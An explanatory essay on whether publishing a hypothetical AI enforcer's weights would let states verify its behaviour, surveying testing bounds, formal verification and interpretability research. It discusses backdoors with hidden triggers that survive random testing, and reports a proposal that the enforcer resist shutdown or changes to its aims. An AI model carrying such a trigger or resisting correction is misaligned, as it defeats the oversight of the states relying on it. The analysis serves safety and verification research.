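# Why publishing an AI enforcer's weights would not reveal its dispositions

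## An AI enforcer, its published parts and its dispositions

An AI enforcer is an AI system with authority to detect and stop violations of a limited set of rules. No such system exists. The idea comes from writing about what governments should do if AI comes to outperform people at nearly everything, which this literature calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). Some writers expect that period to be dangerous even if engineers have by then learned to make AI systems do what their makers intend, because states may fight over who controls the strongest systems and small groups may use AI to build weapons. One proposal is to give a single system the narrow job of keeping the peace, with a mandate written in ordinary language that sets out what it may and must do. States under such a system would want to know beforehand how it would behave. One suggestion is to publish its code and weights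 so that anyone can examine them. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs.

### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, gives a fairly detailed version of the idea. In political theory, a night-watchman state, a concept popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, protects people from violence and theft, keeps its own monopoly on force, and does little else. The essay applies this concept to relations between states. A leading power or a coalition, perhaps the United States and China under a treaty, would build a superhuman system to stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would leave ordinary crime to national police. If an army massed on a border, the system would first warn the government concerned and, if the warning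 failed, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

The system would also watch the world closely enough to catch bioterrorists, block or audit any rival ASI, stop early land-grabs in space, and prevent extortion in negotiations between states. Two more duties matter a good deal for verification. The system should resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance, and the essay suggests that amendments should need a consensus of the major powers. So a state that discovered an unwelcome tendency after the system was running might have no way to remove it. The system should also improve itself or build stronger successors, so weights inspected on the first day would soon be out of date, and each new version would need its own publication.

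Assurance comes in two steps. First, the major powers sign a compromise that sets out the system's duties, much as an AI company's "model spec" sets out how its model should behave. Second, very strong transparency convinces those powers that the builders trained the system on the agreed document and that nobody has given it a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model that stays dormant until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. An enforcer with a backdoor might police every state impartially for years, then stop when it received a phrase that only one government knew.

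The author is optimistic about the compromise but much less sure about the assurance, admitting that it may be "too much to expect" and hoping for something about half as good, with powers that mostly trust the process. If even that much trust is missing, the author offers fallbacks, including an American and a Chinese system that each watch the other side's bloc.

Even if the second step succeeded, the powers would learn only which document the builders used and that there was no hidden trigger. The essay connects these facts to what the system will actually do through its starting assumption that people have basically worked out how to train AI systems they can trust. A government that doubts this assumption needs evidence about the trained system itself, including how it would treat cases the document leaves unclear.

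Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on who would hold power after the first project builds artificial general intelligence, argues that the project's governing board would by default decide which specification the system follows and how to interpret it where it is unclear. Excluded countries might respond by stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety or launching strikes. The note therefore calls for credible reassurances to outsiders, and the builder's own word is unlikely to reassure them.

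### What could be published

An AI system has many more parts than an ordinary program. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), take one apart for lawyers and policymakers, and their account follows its life from training to use. Training code runs over training data and adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data well. The developer then fixes the weights. When someone uses the system, inference code loads them, adds the operator's standing instructions to the user's input, and computes an output, while other software filters what goes in and out, connects the model to tools and keeps logs. For an enforcer, the parts that a builder could publish are these:

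| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished network, including its architecture (the layout of its layers and connections) |
| Weights | Billions of numbers that hold what the network learned in training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator adds to every input |
| Mandate | The enforcer's duties, powers and limits, as the states agreed them |
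| Training code | The program that set the weights, with its settings, including code for any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) |
| Training data | The text, images and other records that the network learned from |
| Records of operation | Logs of inputs, outputs and actions, audit trails and performance measurements |

No single row is enough to determine what the system does. Nobel and colleagues point out that even with full access to the source code, nobody can predict a system's behaviour, since it depends largely on the weights. The weights are not enough either, because two systems with identical weights can act very differently if different software surrounds them. Changing the system prompt alone can greatly change behaviour. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically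 incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". The instruction was one plain English sentence, yet few people reading it beforehand would have predicted the result.

Developers usually release only a few of these parts. An open-weights release consists of the weights and the code to run them. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, the best-known example, subject to Meta's licence, but Meta keeps the training data and training code private. An open-source release includes more, though definitions differ on how much. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. If the developer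 cannot share some of the raw data, a full description is enough, covering where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

The Open Source Initiative drew this line by asking what a person needs to modify a system, rather than to check one. A state that rebuilt the enforcer from a description of its data would have a substantially equivalent system, but would still have to determine whether the two were equivalent in the rare cases it was worried about.

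*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades releases by completeness into three classes, which come closer to what a checker would want. The lowest class requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, such as test results and summaries of the model and its data. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model. The top class adds the datasets themselves and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to the framework, the lowest class lacks the transparency needed to confirm all the producer's claims.

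Releases of the fullest kind exist but are unusual. In November 2025 the non-profit institute Ai2 (2025) released Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the entire training dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It also released the code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Most models that people call open-source are only open-weights, as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* noted, and Ai2 says that "open weights alone aren't enough".

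Releasing an enforcer's weights changes the kind of access outsiders have. People with black-box access, such as users of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the weights and watch the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while it processes an input. Anyone who has the weights, the inference code and hardware that can run them has white-box access. They can question a private copy without the operator's filters and without the operator knowing what they asked. They can also fine-tune the copy, or switch off part of it and see what changes.

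### What it would mean to know the enforcer's dispositions

Here, a system's disposition means what it would do, and how often, in each situation it could meet, including those it has never met. Formally, a disposition maps situations to probabilities of actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the enforcer takes action a in situation s. If the enforcer warns an invading government in 98 of 100 runs of the same situation s, and does nothing in the other two, then π(warn | s) = 0.98.

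For an enforcer built on a language model, one can write down where these probabilities come from. The network reads a text and gives every possible next token a probability. The inference code picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete. If θ stands for the weights, c for the system prompt and s for the situation as the system's inputs describe it, then an output made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ has the probability

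P(y | s) = p_θ(y₁ | c, s) × p_θ(y₂ | c, s, y₁) × … × p_θ(yₙ | c, s, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

and π(a | s) is the sum of P(y | s) over all the outputs that the surrounding software would carry out as action a. Apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, nothing else enters. The weights, the running code and the input fix the whole map. In that sense a government with a complete copy of the enforcer already possesses its dispositions, down to the last decimal place.

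Someone who has an AI enforcer's weights does not thereby know how it would respond to every situation. They can run the model to find out how it responds to any one situation, but there are too many situations to test them all. Suppose that the model distinguishes 100,000 tokens and that a situation report is 1,000 tokens long, which is under two pages of English. There are then 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible reports, and no amount of computing could test every one.

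Size alone is not the trouble. People know plenty of maps that they could never list, multiplication for instance, because a short rule covers every case. Here is an invented enforcement rule in ten lines:

```
for each military unit outside its own country:
    if the host government consents to its presence:
        do nothing
    else if the unit has crossed a border on the agreed list:
        if the council has signed a waiver:
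            do nothing
        else:
            warn the unit's government
            if the unit has not withdrawn after 12 hours:
                disable its vehicles
```

This rule could also apply to an endless number of situations, yet a diplomat can read it in a few minutes and say what it does in all of them. She can also see its faults, since it spares an invader who installs a puppet government and obtains its consent, and anyone who crosses a border that is not on the list. She needs no test runs to learn this, and she can be as sure about a war in fifty years as about one next week.

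Nobody can read a network that way. At one weight per second, a person would need about a thousand years to get through the larger Olmo 3 model, and would find no line that deals with consent. Each output depends on a vast number of weights together, and the developer wrote none of them by hand.

An enforcer made of ten-line rules would still depend on judgement, because a short rule is only as clear as the words in it. Somebody or something has to decide whether a puppet government's consent counts, or whether a column of trucks is a military unit or a relief convoy. Preventing extortion, one of the night watchman's duties, consists almost entirely of such judgements. Builders would use a trained network because they cannot write these judgements down, so the deciding would tend to happen in the network, which is harder to read than the rules.

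This matters most in situations unlike those in the system's training and testing. Tests and logs can show how the enforcer treats familiar kinds of border crossing, but an enforcer meant to keep the peace through a period of very rapid technological change will spend much of its time on unfamiliar cases.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication have a serious argument. If the operator keeps the weights private, outsiders know only what the operator tells them and what they can learn by questioning a machine the operator controls. A rival power has no reason to accept those terms. If the weights are published, outsiders no longer have to take the operator's word about the model, although someone must still check that the published model is the one in use. Publication also lets more people examine the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration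 (NTIA) gathered public comments on open weights for a 2024 report. The National Association of Manufacturers wrote that available weights allow independent examination of whether a model is fit for its purpose, and the EleutherAI Institute wrote that they let many more people than the staff of a few companies work on safety. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* accordingly lists lost transparency among the drawbacks of restricting release.

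The best evidence for the argument comes from computer security, where the same dispute has run for more than a century. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how the system works. They concede that secrecy can make an attacker's job harder, but object that designers come to rely on it and that hidden systems gather uncorrected faults. Open review has a record of finding such faults, and companies now pay strangers to report flaws in their products. When researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data from AOL and Netflix, the field learned that its anonymisation methods did not work. In 2024 the open-source community found and reported an attack planted in the software package XZ (*The Model Openness Framework*), which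 is close to what a treaty power would fear from an enforcer. Open review can be useful even if not every citizen understands the code, as long as competent people whom the citizen has reason to trust are free to inspect it. In a treaty, each power would bring its own experts.

The analogy is imperfect in a few ways. An enforcer's rules depend partly on detecting violations, so a government with a private copy could rehearse an invasion against it until it found a plan that the enforcer didn't notice. Hall and colleagues see a related problem in AI generally, which is that disclosing the measure a system optimises can make that measure easier to game, and they find no good parallel to this in security. Publishing the night watchman would also give every reader a superhuman AI, and the night watchman is supposed to keep such AI from spreading. In practice, the weights might have to be disclosed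 only to inspectors from each treaty power, in a secured building. The inspectors could learn as much from the weights there as they could if the weights were public.

Open review caught faults in software because people had written the code, and a reviewer who read a faulty passage could recognise the fault. An AI enforcer's weights are the product of training and contain no human-written passages to check in this way. Hall and colleagues note that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the data that passes through it, whereas an AI model's properties are bound up with the data that trained it. The question is therefore how far people who have the weights and the code, and can run, probe and alter the system freely, can justifiably say what it would do in a case that nobody has tried.

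## What can be proved from the weights

### What testing alone supports

The simplest thing a government can do with its own copy of the enforcer is to run it on simulated incidents and count the failures. Suppose that it draws 10,000 incidents at random from a large collection and the enforcer handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make such a result less than 5% likely, so the largest value they cannot rule out solves

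(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 clean incidents it stands at 3/10,000, so the enforcer could still fail 300 times in a million. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean tests. A government with the weights could run that many on its own computers.

The bound holds only for situations drawn the same way as the tests, and an invader does not pick a plan at random. Suppose the enforcer has a backdoor triggered by a string of twelve unrelated words. The enforcer would pass almost any number of random tests, and the 3/n bound would be correct, because the string almost never turns up by chance. But the enforcer would still stand aside when a government that knew the string sent it. The bound also excludes novel cases, since the tests can't include a weapon no one has thought of. Some researchers hope to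 estimate a network's accuracy from its structure instead of from samples, but that work belongs to interpretability.

Testing every input instead is impossible, because even a report of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A careful tester would have to test the gibberish too, because a trigger may well be gibberish.

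### How a proof about a network works

Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs at once. It begins with a formal specification, a requirement stated so exactly that a machine can check whether a system meets it. For a neural network, the specification usually gives a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then rewrites the network as a set of constraints. Most of these are ordinary sums, since each unit of the network adds up weighted values from the units before it. The unit's next step is harder to handle. In a common design, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the unit leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Finally, the verifier adds the opposite of the output condition and searches the input range for a counterexample, an input that satisfies all the constraints. If the verifier can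 show that none exists, it has proved the requirement for the whole range.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, work through a tiny network with one input x and two ReLU units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output y = a + b

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and y is required to stay below 0.5. The verifier starts with every value at zero and looks for a case where y is at least 0.5, so it raises y to 0.5. Because y = a + b, it then raises a to 0.5, and because a = max(0, x), it must also raise x to 0.5. Now b is 0 and all the constraints hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the requirement does not hold.

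Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 2. Each unit is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it gives zero), so there are four combinations. With a on and b off, y equals x, which is at most 1. The other three combinations can occur only at x = 0, where y is 0. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and the verifier proved this without running the network on any of them.

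Nobody can write these constraints without the weights, so publication makes formal verification possible. Each treaty power could repeat the proof with its own software. Unlike any number of tests, a proof also covers inputs that nobody has imagined, provided they fall within the stated range.

### How far verification has come

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the 3/n rule would still allow a failure rate of up to two in a million. The verifier instead proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying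 on in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

Each network has only 300 ReLU units, but because each unit can be on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one or rules one out without the work growing explosively as networks get larger. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

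NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, though, and many real cases are much easier. If the input range is narrow, a verifier can calculate limits on the sum that reaches each unit. When the sum stays positive over the whole range, the unit is always on, and fixing it as on tightens the limits on later units. Katz and colleagues found that once they had tried both settings for about 10% of the units, the limits often determined all the others. Even so, checking one property took about 110 hours across 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

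The best verifiers now handle these networks with little difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 questions about the aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The main track of this annual competition had 3,373 problems, and the winner solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Two people at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, which solved only 56 fewer, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Such tools may well speed up progress in the field.

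The problems themselves are a long way from an enforcer:

| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's known variants gets the same label |
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | Advice meets a stated condition across ranges of five inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if every pixel value shifts by at most 1/255 of the full scale |
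| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label after changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The larger version of Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, is more than 200 times the size of the largest network here. That comparison understates the gap, because language models are transformers, which have many more kinds of operation than a plain ReLU network. The transformer benchmark uses layers that were deliberately cut down so that verifiers might be able to handle them, and Olmo 3 is about 400,000 times as large as the resulting network. A few other benchmarks contain bigger transformers, but those take only four or five numbers as input.

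The sentence classifier is the only language benchmark. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that labels those numbers. One of the network's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The proof covers a box around the numbers for the known variants of a question. Whether a new wording would fall inside that box depends on the language model, which nobody has verified.

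In most of the image problems, the verifier tries to prove that a particular picture keeps its label under tiny changes. Such a proof doesn't cover a novel case, which is by definition far from any example. The problems that do cover every state a system could be in come from control engineering, where the networks have at most 4,000 weights and six inputs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and an early prototype gave 955. Many of the methods assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, and Ladner and colleagues concede that a verdict very close to a boundary can change depending on how the network is run. For a treaty, the obvious remedy is a verifier that writes out a proof that a rival's software can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually.

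### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that no progress in verification could ever be enough, because mathematics rules out the goal. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (apart from trivial properties that all programs have or all lack). Alfonseca and colleagues used the same body of theory in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* to argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will take no unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputes press accounts that took this to rule out complex AI systems without unintended consequences. It points out that if those accounts were right, the well-established field of formal verification would be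 in trouble.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving how a published network will behave, for two reasons. First, it rules out only a procedure that works on every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as a diplomat can for the ten-line enforcement rule. Second, the theorem depends on programs that may run forever, and a fixed network with limits on the length of its inputs and outputs always stops. Such a network also has a finite number of inputs, so a machine could in principle run them all and record the results. The question is therefore decidable, though there are so many inputs that answering it this way would take an enormous, perhaps infeasible, amount of computation.

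The theorem is a bigger obstacle if the enforcer writes software and builds its own successors, as the night-watchman essay proposes, because a checker might then have to assess almost any program. The powers could still require a proof for every successor and reject any without one. This would exclude some safe successors, which seems tolerable.

### Requirements that nobody can formalise

Even if faster computers and better algorithms made verification fast, the powers would still have to write down what they wanted to prove. Every requirement in the competition is a condition on numbers. To express "the enforcer never assists unlawful aggression" in that form, someone would have to specify which of the possible situation reports describe unlawful aggression, including the ones with puppet governments and disputed borders. Writing a program that could do this reliably would mean solving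 most of the problem of building an enforcer.

Verification researchers sometimes work around this kind of gap with a second network. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the apparent distance of a vehicle in a picture, so the proposers had another trained network estimate it, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. In principle, one could likewise prove that an enforcer issues a warning whenever a judge network classifies a situation as aggression. But the powers would then need to know the judge's dispositions, which is the same problem they had with the enforcer.

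Formal requirements can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether the aircraft networks would ever rate "carry on" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. The behaviour was later found to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the requirement hadn't allowed for that. A mandate in ordinary language will give experts many more opportunities for this kind of mistake than a requirement for a system with five inputs.

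Some useful limits on an enforcer are easy to formalise. For example, a short program between the network and the weapons could block any command to disable vehicles until 12 hours after a logged warning. Engineers could prove that program correct whatever the network outputs, even in cases nobody had foreseen. The proof would give states real assurance, though almost entirely from the published code rather than the weights. It would not show whether the enforcer would warn the right government, or warn anyone at all.

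### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) define in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Each approach combines three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The paper argues that since critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, AI systems that become at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict, and that above some level of risk developers should have to supply the proof.

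The approach is more promising than the small size of today's verifiable networks suggests, because nobody has to prove anything about the largest network involved. A powerful, untrusted AI could design a smaller controller and search for the proof, and a small, trusted program would check the result. Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding it. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, the director of a British programme in this area, gave the example of a Lyapunov function, which behaves rather like energy in a pendulum with friction. If engineers can show that it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. A monitor can also compare events with the world model during operation, and a backup controller can take over if something looks wrong.

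Ordinary software provides a precedent. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and formally verified components such as the operating-system core seL4 held up. Such proofs used to require an enormous amount of skilled labour as systems grew, but AI may now do that work. States might not need to see the weights. Ammann is interested in certificates that outsiders can check without access to sensitive information, though she says the existing methods need more work.

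Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the knowledge one proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes verified software tools but does not think they can replace other work on AI safety.

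This objection is particularly strong for an enforcer. To prove that the night watchman would stop every engineered pathogen, its builders would need the biology that Hatfield-Dodds has in mind, and to prove that it would recognise extortion, they would need a mathematical model of governments that bluff. AI can make proofs easier to produce, but a proof based on a false world model is still worthless. Ammann partly agrees. She writes that as proof search expands, trust depends more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

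The British programme has narrowed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, started it to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid (ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024)). A year later Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving quickly, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without that research. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

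According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for that phase has gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme is due to end in 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The possible later applications it lists range from medical devices to vaccine supply chains, but they don't include the judgement of a general-purpose AI model.

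## What interpretability can read in a network

Unlike formal verification, which needs an exact requirement and, so far, a small network, interpretability can start without either. Researchers study a network's weights and activations to try to explain why it behaves as it does. Many want to turn the weights back into an algorithm that a person can read, an effort that Sawant and Krejčí (2026) survey in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. If they managed this for an enforcer, a government could check how the enforcer treats puppet governments as easily as a diplomat reads the ten-line rule.

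Publishing the weights would give interpretability researchers nearly all the raw material they need. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone training a network can record every weight and activation, so the main obstacle to a theory is the network's complexity rather than any difficulty in observing it. Even a network with a few hundred weights has this complexity.

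### A network with ten weights

In January 2026 the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that serve as test cases for interpretability. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 weights and performs one simple task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

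The smallest of these networks takes a list of two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It reads the numbers one at a time and has two hidden units, u and v, that carry information from one step to the next. ARC worked out a version with hand-picked weights that always gets the answer right. Both units start at zero, and when the network reads a number x, it updates them together:

new u = max(0, −u + v + x)

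new v = max(0, u − v − x)

After the last number, the network scores the first position u − v and the second position v − u, then picks the position with the higher score. It has ten weights in total, each +1 or −1.

Given the list (3, 1), the network first reads the 3, so u is max(0, 3) = 3, v is max(0, −3) = 0, and the hidden state is (3, 0). After it reads the 1, u is max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and v is max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2, so the hidden state is (0, 2). The scores are (−2, 2), so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is.

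To see why this works for every list, let the two numbers be a and b. After the first step, u − v equals a, whether a is positive or negative. The second step therefore gives u = max(0, b − a) and v = max(0, a − b), and the first position's score is b − a, which is positive exactly when a is the smaller number. The network subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign of the result to choose its answer. Anyone who understands this knows what the network will do with a pair of numbers nobody has tried, and the treaty powers want this kind of knowledge about an enforcer.

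### Where the trained network goes wrong

Training produced a different, less tidy set of ten weights. The trained network gives the wrong position for about 1 in 13,000 random pairs, a figure ARC derived from the weights alone.

Each pair (a, b) can be plotted as a point on a plane. Each hidden unit is either on or off at each step, and while this on/off pattern stays the same, the scores are weighted sums of a and b. The patterns divide the plane into six wedges that meet at zero. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is c·a − d·b, where c and d are positive numbers that depend on the weights. A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line a = b.

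Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal, and ARC could show from c and d that the network is always right in those four. The diagonal runs through the other two, where c and d are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). In these two, the network therefore changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the diagonal. It makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between the two lines.

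The rest is geometry. Two lines whose slopes are close to 1 and differ by 1/2,048 meet at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one sliver on each side of zero, so together they take up 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π radians in a full circle. ARC draws the numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes every direction from zero equally likely. The error rate is therefore about

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

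which is very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network.

### ARC's two standards

ARC calls such a result a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its structure rather than inferred from trial runs. A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, one could guess that it is right 10% of the time without looking at its weights. ARC therefore has two ways of judging how good an estimate is.

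One way to judge a mechanistic method is to compare its error with that of random sampling, for the same amount of computation. For the ten-weight network, ARC needed a handful of arithmetic operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. ARC conjectures that, given suitable hints about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) says that ARC reorganised its work around this goal because it is more concrete than earlier ones and closer to useful applications.

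ARC's other standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that could equally have gone either way counts as one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 counts as 11. For the ten-weight network, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparing c with d in the four easy wedges, and 22 bits for the two near-matches on the diagonal, for a total of 40. Training selects a network out of many possible ones, and one can measure that selection in bits too. ARC says it fully understands a network when the explanation has no more bits of surprise than training used to select the network, and it thinks 40 is plausibly low enough.

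This rules out explanations that merely list everything the network does. The number of wedges in a deep network grows exponentially with the number of layers or steps, so checking them one by one would produce far more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and little understanding.

### From 10 weights to 432

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | ARC's understanding |
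|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

For the network with 32 weights, checking every wedge was already too crude, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the work. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network but is less sure than with the smaller one.

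The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units, and ARC can explain what five of them do. One approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if they were all negative. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. After the list 2, 5, 3, 9, the first unit would hold about 5 and the second about 4. The other three compute similar quantities, such as the largest number excluding one particular entry. These are useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units, and it is more accurate than the trained one.

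But most of the other eleven units have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to units in its hand-built network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors grow as the units get more complicated. ARC still has no good way to derive the 95.3% figure from what it knows about the units. It has challenged others to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network, and says it would consider that a major research breakthrough.

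Some readers of ARC's post took up the challenge. One found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four units. Another, Keane, found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every number except the two largest is set to zero, and that switching off almost any unit badly impairs the network. Keane then described how the network's final hidden state encodes the position of the answer. ARC replied that this was getting close, but that a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane responded by showing that knowing which units are on at each step lets one combine the steps into a single linear operation and study that.

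Nobody appears to have met the challenge since. Later in 2026, ARC announced a public contest on a related problem and still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". The larger Olmo 3 model has about 74 million times as many weights as the network in the challenge.

### Predicting networks before training

ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes its method for estimating the average output of a plain layered network without running it. The method takes the spread of possible inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

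The results for rare events, which random tests tend to miss, are more relevant to an enforcer. With about as much computation as n runs would take, ARC's method could sometimes estimate, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/n.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. In the first phase of the contest, which used 32-layer networks, clever sampling methods did best, according to a participant who writes as jamesrahenry. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. The second phase, with a deadline of 17 October 2026, uses wider networks with 16 layers (AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026)). These should suit the formulas better.

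Training is a harder obstacle than depth. ARC's method assumes that the activations roughly follow a bell curve, and training creates structure that breaks this assumption. Even if ARC solves that problem, an estimate, like a proof, needs a precise definition of the event, and nobody has one for unlawful aggression.

ARC's standard is strict, and inspectors can still learn a lot about a network that fails it. If an inspector found that one government's name reliably switched off the enforcer's response to invasions, that would be very important to know, even if the inspector couldn't derive any error rates. Most work on large models aims for this kind of partial knowledge.

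### Features and circuits in large models

Individual units in a language model are usually hard to interpret. Models represent many more concepts than they have units, so they spread each concept over many units, and each unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo it. It rewrites an activation vector h (the list of values at one point in the model) as a sum

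h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength. Training pushes the sum to be close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A researcher then looks at the texts that make a feature strong and gives it a label. To test the label, the researcher can strengthen the feature and see whether the model's output changes accordingly. The features tend to be easier to interpret than single units, but they have been less useful in practice than many people hoped. A team at Google DeepMind reported negative results when it used them for practical tasks and moved them down its list of priorities (*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*).

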